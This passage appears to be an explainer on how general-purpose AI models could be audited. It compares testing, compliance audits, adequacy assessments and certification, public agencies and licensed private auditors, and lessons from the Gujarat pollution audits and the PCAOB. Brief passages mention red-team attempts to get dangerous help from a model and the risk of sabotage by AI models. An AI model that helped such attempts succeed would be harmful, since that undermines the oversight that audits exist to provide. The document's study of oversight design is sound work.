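# Independent audit bodies for general-purpose AI models and their regulatory jurisdiction

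## What is an audit of a general-purpose AI model?

An audit of a general-purpose AI model is a structured examination of the model, or of the company that trained it (the developer), by someone independent of the developer and against a stated standard. General-purpose models are the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results, but outsiders have few ways to check them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers, governments and rival developers cannot see whether a developer keeps its safety promises, and that the developer's own board and much of its staff may not be able to either.

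Many proposals to close this gap are called "audits", but they differ greatly. Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that people use the terms auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) interchangeably, and then expect different results from them. The confusion matters most in law, because a legislator who votes for audits may get a laboratory test of a model or a check of a company's paperwork.

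### One model, many products

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems and applications. The typical example in the Act's *Recital 99* is a large generative model, which produces text, images, audio or video. Under *Recital 97*, a model is only a component, and it becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models.

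Under product-safety law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, and an assessor checks that it does that job safely. The EU AI Act applies the same logic to AI systems. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions, and its "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose. This works for software that reads chest X-rays, because the assessor knows the patients, the task and the errors that matter. A language model has no such purpose. The same model may summarise a lawsuit, advise a person with diabetes and write code for a power company, all through products its developer does not know about.

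*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes audits at three levels: the developer's governance, the model before release, and each application built on it. According to the paper, general-purpose models are hard to audit because one company trains a model and many others adapt it, whereas previously one company designed a model for one use. This makes harm hard to judge apart from context, and makes it less clear who is responsible when harm occurs. The paper argues against auditing only the finished products, because some faults, such as those in the training data, arise with the developer and are best dealt with there.

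Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add a practical reason for starting with the developer: improvements to a model carry over to the many products that depend on it. However, an auditor of the model works without knowing its final use. The auditor can test whether the model will explain how to culture a pathogen, but someone has to examine a hospital's chatbot to find out whether it gives the right dose.

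### Four activities that share a name

**Testing** means determining an object's characteristics by a set procedure, as defined in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work. In AI, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves is usually called an evaluation. Testers might ask the model several hundred virology questions, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. A score of 60% on the virology questions is a fact about the model, but deciding whether that score makes the model too dangerous to release takes a separate judgement.

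**A compliance audit** checks whether a developer followed the law or its own rules. Those rules are often set out in a safety framework, the developer's written policy for finding and limiting severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to a count cited by Homewood and colleagues. General promises are hard for an outsider to check. The reviewer can grade each promise as written, which takes little work but leaves much open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can translate its promises into controls, specific measures that either exist or do not, and the reviewer then tests a random selection. Homewood and colleagues use "review" when the rules are voluntary and "audit" when they are legal duties, though few others make this distinction. Audits of legal duties tend to be more formal and provide higher assurance.

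In **an adequacy assessment**, the auditor judges whether a developer's rules and safeguards are good enough. Without one, a developer can pass an audit by promising little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. An auditor could confirm that claim without making anyone safer. But assessing adequacy requires a standard that the developer did not write, and few exist. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI as still in development, which leaves it unclear what requirements AI systems and their assessors should meet. For now, assessors have to rely heavily on their own judgement, and competent assessors may well disagree. They may also be assessing different things. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes between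 whether a developer handles today's risks and whether it is on track to handle later ones. The second kind of assessment depends on much more contentious assumptions about where AI is going.

**Certification**, as ISO/IEC defines it, is a third party's attestation that an object meets specified requirements. The issuer can suspend or withdraw the attestation, which does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. The meaning of a certificate depends on the object assessed. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organization manages AI, so a certificate under it is evidence that the company has orderly procedures but gives very little information about how a particular model behaves. The EU AI Act does not provide a way to certify the model as a product either, because its conformity assessment checks high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose model on its own is not a system.

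Buck divides this list into work that generates facts and work that analyses evidence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. METR's review of a report that Anthropic wrote about the risk of sabotage by its models is an example of analysing evidence. Buck thinks the skills differ so much that one organization need not do both, and finds it odd that well-known papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two.

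The point is sound as advice on staffing, since a specialist in breaking into servers has no special skill in judging how a board makes decisions. It is weaker as an argument against giving one body responsibility for both, because an auditor who can only read the developer's evidence must rely on the tests the developer chose to run. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria for this reason, and they would let an auditor subcontract the specialist work.

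### Who reviews, and who vouches for the reviewer

Standards bodies classify reviewers by their interest in the result. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the provider, or a consultant it controls, carries out a first-party review. A second party, such as a purchaser, has a user's interest in what is being reviewed. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Governments are harder to classify. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as second parties, while NIST, the US standards agency, gives government a separate role.

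Writers on AI often use "second party" and "third party" differently from standards bodies. In the literature that Bogen surveys, a second party is a reviewer under contract to the company being reviewed. A testing firm that a developer hires may therefore be a third party in the standards sense but a second party in the AI sense. The label is a poor guide to independence, which Bogen prefers to treat as a matter of degree. Independence depends on who chooses the systems and the questions, who decides on publication, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the same client. METR was an outside organization, yet it has said that its early work with developers should not be considered meaningful oversight.

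Someone must also decide who is fit to be an auditor, and there are several ways to do it.

- **Registration** puts a person or firm on an official list. In the UK government's usage it applies to individuals: an authority checks a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as it does for dentists and lawyers.
- **Accreditation** is a formal finding that an assessing organization is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. UKAS, the British accreditation service, is developing it for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. There are two layers here: UKAS vouches for the certifier, and the certifier vouches for the developer.
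- **Licensing** is legal permission. An unlicensed firm may not do the work, or its reports do not count for the purposes of the law, and the government can take the licence away.

Accreditation need not come from the state. Its authority can rest on contracts or market acceptance, as ISO/IEC note, so a firm without it may remain free to sell its services. The terms are also used loosely. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies, "registers" audit firms, but this registration is in effect a licence, because a firm without it may not audit a listed company. The board also sets standards for audit firms, inspects them and disciplines them, as Brundage and colleagues describe.

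Most of the system for certifying and accrediting AI auditors is still being developed. In September 2025, the UK government found that some AI assurance certifications existed but that no UKAS-accredited organization had issued any of them. It judged the market too young to get the full benefit of accreditation and chose to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs.

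### When an audit can happen

The natural times to audit a model are before the developer's own staff start using it, before its public release, after a major change, and at regular intervals. Public debate has focused on audits before public release, usually called "pre-deployment" testing.

A company also deploys a model when it uses the model internally, which it may do well before release or without ever releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers might keep some dangerous systems for internal use only, where tests of public products cannot reach them. Even before release, someone can steal a model, and a model with access to the company's own computers can do damage there.

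European law shows how the gap arises. The duties on general-purpose models apply once a company places the model on the market, meaning that it first supplies the model to others for distribution or use. A recital of the EU AI Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, the most capable class, should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. But the recital also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that uses its newest model for AI research could argue that this exclusion applies.

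An audit before release also goes out of date as developers adjust the model, the surrounding software changes, and users find new things to do with it. According to Brundage and colleagues, a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Reviews at fixed intervals help, but staff may improve their habits just before an audit and relax afterwards. Homewood and colleagues observe that tying reviews to releases makes this an advantage, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest. However, these reviews can delay releases, which companies will resist, and problems can grow unnoticed during long gaps between releases.

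Brundage and colleagues would match the audit method to how quickly its subject changes. They would periodically review governance and safety culture in depth, because these change slowly. New releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. This is the most convincing of the timetables, but it would be demanding for auditors and developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest only one compliance review a year, even in the most thorough version of their scheme.

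### An example

Suppose that a fictional developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model named Heron. Larkfield's safety framework contains a promise to keep the model's safety case accurate after release. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.)

To find out what Heron can do, the testers ask a version without safeguards difficult questions about dangerous viruses, and it answers 70% of them correctly. Then they try 200 times to talk the version that customers will get into helping, and succeed three times.

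The compliance auditor breaks the promise about the safety case into checks, much like those in a mock checklist by Homewood and colleagues. The auditor does not judge whether three is a large number. The checks cover whether Larkfield has named two people to monitor the safety case, whether the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents, whether someone sorts user feedback, and whether Larkfield holds a meeting after each release and a threat review every quarter. Larkfield passes every check except the quarterly review, which nobody has held since spring.

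The adequacy assessor uses the same facts to ask whether a quarterly review is frequent enough for a model that changes every few weeks. Three successes in 200 attempts may be an acceptable rate for a casual user but too high for an attacker who can try ten thousand times. The assessor also notes that the framework does not mention cyberattacks.

The certifier needs a published standard and a specific thing to assess against it. Larkfield can seek a certificate for its management system, and a medical company that builds a triage tool on Heron can seek one for the tool, but neither certificate would mean that Heron is safe.

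If Larkfield held the missing review, it would be fully compliant and receive its certificate, but the three successful attacks would still work just as well. If its engineers have been using Heron since June to write the company's own software, all four examinations came after the model's first real use had begun.

### The three questions of jurisdiction

An audit body's jurisdiction is the territory over which it has authority. Three questions mark it out.

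A law can select models for audit by the computing power used to train them, which a developer can calculate before anyone tests the model. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use capability, and count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Capability is more closely related to risk, but it has to be measured, and the threshold moves constantly. Requiring audits only for models released on the market is simple, but leaves out models that companies keep internal.

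Safety frameworks, audit proposals and laws differ in the harms they cover. Safety frameworks typically deal with catastrophes, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Systemic risk in the EU AI Act includes risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, if they come specifically from the most advanced capabilities. An audit body that covers more harms will more often overlap with regulators already responsible for them.

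An audit body might only have the power to publish its findings, or it might also be able to order a developer to correct a fault, remove an auditor from the approved list, or forbid a release. In the voluntary reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, the developer decides whether a bad result delays anything. A statute could use the term "audit body" for very different institutions, such as one that examines a long list of harms but can only publish its findings, and one that watches for two or three catastrophes and can stop a launch.

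## Who should do the auditing, a public body or private firms?

Proposals for auditing general-purpose models differ in who employs the examiners. In some, public officials examine the model and decide whether the developer may sell it. In others, private firms examine the model and the state supervises the firms. Most of these designs date from before 2025, and several borrow from an older institution, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

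### Approval by a state agency

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) proposed an agency for software similar to the FDA, which must approve a new medicine before a drug company may sell it in the United States. The agency would sort algorithms into classes and could keep the riskiest, such as those that steer self-driving cars, off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. Tutt thought criminal law and lawsuits for damages could not adequately address the harms that complex algorithms can cause.

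AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that required approval gives companies a stronger incentive than fines do. A company that fails the FDA's review cannot sell its drug, whereas a large technology company can plan for fines as a yearly expense. Approval also produces knowledge, since companies have to study their products to pass. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

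The most serious objection is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Large companies can survive the wait, but start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* also warns that approval could become a box-ticking exercise and that the agency could come to serve the industry it oversees.

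Tutt's trials also fit general-purpose models badly. Such a model has no single stated use, so the agency would have to choose which uses to test. It could ignore effectiveness and test only for a few severe dangers, but then it would be much narrower than the FDA.

The campaign group ControlAI would require permission even earlier, before training begins. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the AI safety institutes, the testing centres that several governments have set up, into national regulators that issue three licences:

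- A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. The application would include plans for limiting risks and shutting the system down.
- A data centre or cloud company would need a compute licence if its capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ operations per second. This threshold is low: a data centre of exactly that size would have to run for about three years to train a model at the first threshold.
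- Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval unless the new product made the model significantly more capable.

The regulator could also revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal cases against developers who break its prohibitions. One prohibition bars AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Taken literally, this would cover the coding tools developers use to build their next model. Another bars systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, but the brief gives no test for this. A more basic weakness is that developers apply for the training licence before there is a model to examine, so the regulator can only judge their plans.

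The EU AI Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations to presume that a model poses systemic risk. It imposes duties on the provider of such a model but does not require a licence to train one.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can write technical rules for AI quickly enough. They also object to leaving the rules to industry, because choices such as how to weigh innovation against public safety belong to elected governments. Their answer, which they first published in 2019 as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, is to let governments set the goals and private firms work out the methods. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate.)

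The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one and may switch to another. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because every licence requires the same outcome. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

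Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to biological weapons. The government announces when it will license testing firms and the date by which each frontier developer must have hired one. A group of experts then licenses firms whose testing justifies "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. At first the experts use their own judgement to decide what counts as high confidence, and they add firmer criteria as the science improves.

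The same firm could hold licences in several countries. A developer could then satisfy several governments by dealing with one private regulator, while each government kept its own goals.

A private regulator could win clients by going easy on them. Hadfield and Clark accept that the scheme fails if governments do not pay for proper supervision. They cite credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing, whose oversight by the US aviation regulator was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

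The scheme is also difficult to apply to frontier AI because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. One advantage of the scheme is that a government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and this advantage largely disappears when there are so few companies. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that an industry of two or three companies could sustain competing regulators.

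The licensed private auditor has nevertheless been the most influential part of their proposal. It now appears in US laws and bills as the "independent verification organization".

### A board that supervises the auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 existing audit systems, including nursing-home inspections and organic food labels. Auditors in every system had some access to confidential information, which outside investigators of AI have struggled to get. NYU researchers who studied Facebook's advertising, for example, received a cease-and-desist order.

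Raji and colleagues therefore suggest an oversight board like the one for company auditors. It would set the scope and standards of audits, vet the auditors and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also control auditors' access to models. NIST's face recognition tests are a precedent, because companies run their models through a special interface that protects the models during testing.

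Raji and colleagues prefer accrediting auditors, perhaps through a professional organization, to having governments license them. They cite substantial evidence that licensing reduces the supply of a service, and several studies of accountants and dentists that found no improvement in quality from stricter rules. They would also open auditing to journalists, law firms and public interest groups, because academics tend to pursue questions that are new to research, which may not be those that matter to the people affected.

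This openness suits the cases that motivated the proposal, such as biased hiring software, where more investigators will probably find more faults. It is harder to defend for dangerous capabilities, since a successful attempt to get weapons advice out of a model can show others how to do it. Raji and colleagues also leave open whether a law, a regulator or the industry should create the board, though only a board with legal powers could force an unwilling developer to open its systems.

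Brundage and colleagues describe a similar institution for frontier AI that would set baseline standards and could fine auditors and withdraw their credentials. It might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. They see speed as a problem because standards usually take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months.

Such a board would also have to define an adequate audit before it could fairly punish bad ones, and it would have little established practice to build on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of whole AI systems. More than half of the documents do not specify a role for the auditor, and about two-thirds of the audits are only concepts or proposals.

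### How to choose between public and private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine areas where mistakes can have serious consequences: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All the cases are American except online platforms, which it studies under EU law. It treats developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence as separate tasks that different institutions can do, and identifies who does each in every case.

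They then rated each area as high, medium or low on several factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality:

- **Uncertainty of risk** is how poorly people understand the dangers. Stein and colleagues estimate it from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.
- **Harm to third parties** is the damage to people outside the transaction. The estimate comes from the UK's National Risk Register, which lists the likelihood and impact of national emergencies.
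- **Cost of verification** depends on how invasive the tests must be. Checking the logic of a document is cheap, while experiments under real conditions are expensive.
- **Sensitivity of information** reflects the strictest secrecy rules that apply to what an auditor will see.

They also considered market concentration, the scarcity of auditors' skills (measured by salaries) and public attention (measured by news results). Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average across all factors was 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity and 2.43 for aviation, two fields where public bodies are heavily involved. It was 1.43 for radio devices, where private auditors collect and judge the evidence and public bodies mostly check the auditors.

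Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. The second is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, and how many audits there will be. The third is to match these needs to a type of auditor: a public body, a private auditor the government appoints, one the company chooses, or the company's own staff.

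The procedure has a weak foundation because Stein and colleagues describe how industries divide auditing between public bodies and private firms but do not measure whether the results are good. Aviation is one of their leading examples of heavy public involvement, yet Hadfield and Clark use its regulator as a warning about poor oversight. The criteria also do not always predict who does the auditing. An appendix rates information about radio devices as highly sensitive, yet private auditors dominate that field. It rates information about medical software as not sensitive, yet the FDA is closely involved there. The procedure is most useful as a list of questions, and its scores deserve little weight.

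For advanced AI, the average falls between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on assumptions about the risks and the market. This range runs from near the bottom of the nine cases to above nuclear cybersecurity, so Stein and colleagues recommend different auditors for different audits. They want public bodies to take part directly in tests for critical risks that require sensitive information and access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and most security practices, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. A public body would accredit these firms and penalize poor work.

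Even this divided system would need a large public staff, which Stein and colleagues estimate at hundreds of auditors for a country like the United States if the risks prove to be high. They asked 11 specialists how many people it would take to audit one model. If the risks were high, expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, while documenting the developer's quality controls would take one to three people for two to eight weeks. These are rough guesses, and the national total rests partly on comparing AI's revenue with that of other industries, so it would rise with sales even if the number of models stayed the same.

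### Two audits of one model

Suppose a model needs two audits, one to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon and another to test whether it can answer a retailer's customers without inventing a refund policy or quoting the wrong price. Stein and colleagues excluded audits of finished products from their study, but their criteria can be used for both audits.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Customer service |
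|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of risk | High: it is unclear how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do | Low: the likely mistakes are familiar |
| Harm to third parties | High: victims may have no connection to the developer or the user | Low: losses fall mainly on the retailer and its customers |
| Cost of verification | High: specialists may need weeks to test the model | Low: a tester can compare thousands of answers with the retailer's policies |
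| Sensitivity of information | High: the results could guide an attacker | Low, if the tester uses invented customer records |

At the first step, the weapons audit is critical by every criterion and needs an independent auditor. The customer-service audit is not critical, so the company could choose the auditor, but Stein and colleagues would allow this only if the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard procedure. People would therefore first have to agree on a standard test of customer service.

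The second step leads to the same conclusion. There are few frontier developers, so a public body could examine each major model even if it worked slowly. Governments also employ weapons scientists with security clearance, although they would need to recruit machine-learning engineers. Auditing customer service systems could involve thousands of retailers, each with its own policies and frequent updates. A public body would soon have a long backlog, while many private firms already know how to test software.

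At the third step, the public body or its appointed experts would collect and judge the evidence on weapons, with the developer's help. For customer service, a private firm would collect and judge the evidence, and a public body would check the firm's competence. These answers could change. If a city used the same model to handle emergency calls, mistakes could kill people and the audit would become critical. Private firms could take on more of the weapons testing as methods settle. Stein and colleagues report that public bodies in aviation and healthcare learned from their access to companies, wrote more standard guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms.

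Developing the weapons tests is a separate job, and the government need not do all of it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues adapt the criteria to this question. They would have government scientists write the tests for advanced weapons, because these may draw on classified information and require deep access to the model. Testing whether a model helps people use public information doesn't require classified information, so they would fund several outside groups to develop those tests, and might also require developers to build tests that others can verify.

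Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, would give the weapons audit to licensed private firms. They think the main shortage is of new testing methods, and that public employees lack the incentives to invent them. Stein and colleagues worry more about independence and secrecy, and note that public bodies have built up expertise before. More than 70% of the FDA's device reviewers, for example, are technical specialists. Both concerns are reasonable, and dividing the work as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest would address much of each. Private groups could invent many of the tests, while public examiners ran the most dangerous ones and judged the results.

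### Is there a profession to do the work?

Leaving the less critical audits to private firms works only if competent firms exist. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance in 2024, but found that the quality of their services was unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Firms also struggled to hire people with all the necessary skills, which are likely to include machine learning, law and AI governance.

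The government considered certifying people, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms, and decided to start with people. Certifying a method, such as a test for bias, could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the method harder to update. It can also be slow, as certifying a cybersecurity product under one international scheme takes six months to a year on average. Accrediting firms would require common rules for firms that sell very different services.

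For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts about what an AI auditing profession would need. The interviewees agreed that auditors should have technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify that they have it. Some wanted technical standards to make the work consistent, while others found that standards narrowed what they could examine. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, since auditing a bank's software takes different knowledge from auditing a social media platform.

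Some evidence from other fields suggests that training helps. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

Trained auditors also need access to information about the systems they assess, and assurance firms told the UK government that they lacked it. Their clients may fear for trade secrets, put commercial deadlines first or not recognize the risks. The government has asked a group of professional and standards bodies to map what information each kind of audit requires, as a basis for guidelines. Those guidelines may be enough for a company that wants a good report to show its customers, but a developer with something to hide has little reason to follow them. The government has put off deciding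 how to enforce them.

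## What happens when a company chooses and pays its auditor?

In most industries, a company chooses its own auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm. This gives the auditor a financial reason to overlook serious faults, because reporting one may lose the client and leniency may attract others.

Even if most auditors are honest, a company with something to hide needs to find only one lenient firm. A lenient firm that has decided its conclusions in advance can also skip the tests and charge less than its competitors.

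Credit ratings offer some evidence that this happens. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. But companies that bring in a lot of business may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment to avoid this problem.

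### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise.

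Hardly anyone trusted the reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants under the ordinary system paid about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors charging less were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, which they picked at random. The new rules ran for two years and had four parts:

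- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
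- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

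Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from their boilers, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

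About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

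The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports probably changed behaviour most there because those plants were the most likely to face a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

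Assignment, central payment and back-checks began together, and the fee was almost double the usual price, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the checks. An assigned auditor will still skip tests if the fee does not cover them.

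Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, which started a year later. Reported pollution jumped when the payments began, but only in the plants under the new rules. Those plants all got the change at once, however, so something else could have caused the jump.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive and warn that the effect could weaken over time, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

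### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Enron, one of the largest companies in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, so Andersen risked losing both the audit and the other work if it disputed the accounts. As investigations began, Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm was left.

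Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives who prepare the accounts, chooses the firm. The Act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and requires the partner in charge to change every five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt this.

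The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for several of the proposed AI audit boards. The SEC appoints its members and approves its standards and budget. Each year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and look for what the board calls Part I.A deficiencies, which mean that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. In its latest report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of 64 audits and pointed out that the accounts themselves may still be correct.

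The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to contest the findings before the board. It can then ask the SEC to review them. The board must publish a report on every inspection of a firm that audits listed companies, but parts of it, including criticisms of the firm's quality control, can stay confidential.

The board can also fine auditors or revoke their registration. It brought 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Penalties against auditors halved to $17.6 million but stayed above the average of the previous five years. In November 2026 the board moved to revoke the registration of 97 firms. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes this as the largest mass revocation in the board's history.

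### Are company audits getting better?

Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their combined deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023 and fell to 20% in 2024. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports a rate of 8% for the 2025 inspections. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

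Smaller firms have generally done worse. Inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). They also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

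In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the firms' latest results. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. When rates fell the year before, the PCAOB announced the improvement and credited its own efforts, but Kramer found no similar explanation this time. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings, though he admits this is speculation.

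The older figures partly weaken his case, since a rate of 8% is less surprising when the same firms managed 12% in 2020. But they also make the rate harder to trust. It more than doubled in two years and then fell by two-thirds in the next three, which may reflect stricter and then gentler inspectors as much as changes in the audits. Outsiders cannot tell, because the law keeps exchanges between inspectors and firms confidential. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, also stresses that inspections are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

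A comparison of foreign auditors gives better evidence on whether inspection works. Some governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries were not a random sample, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment, but it concerns inspection without a change in who pays the auditor.

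### Can the accounting board survive?

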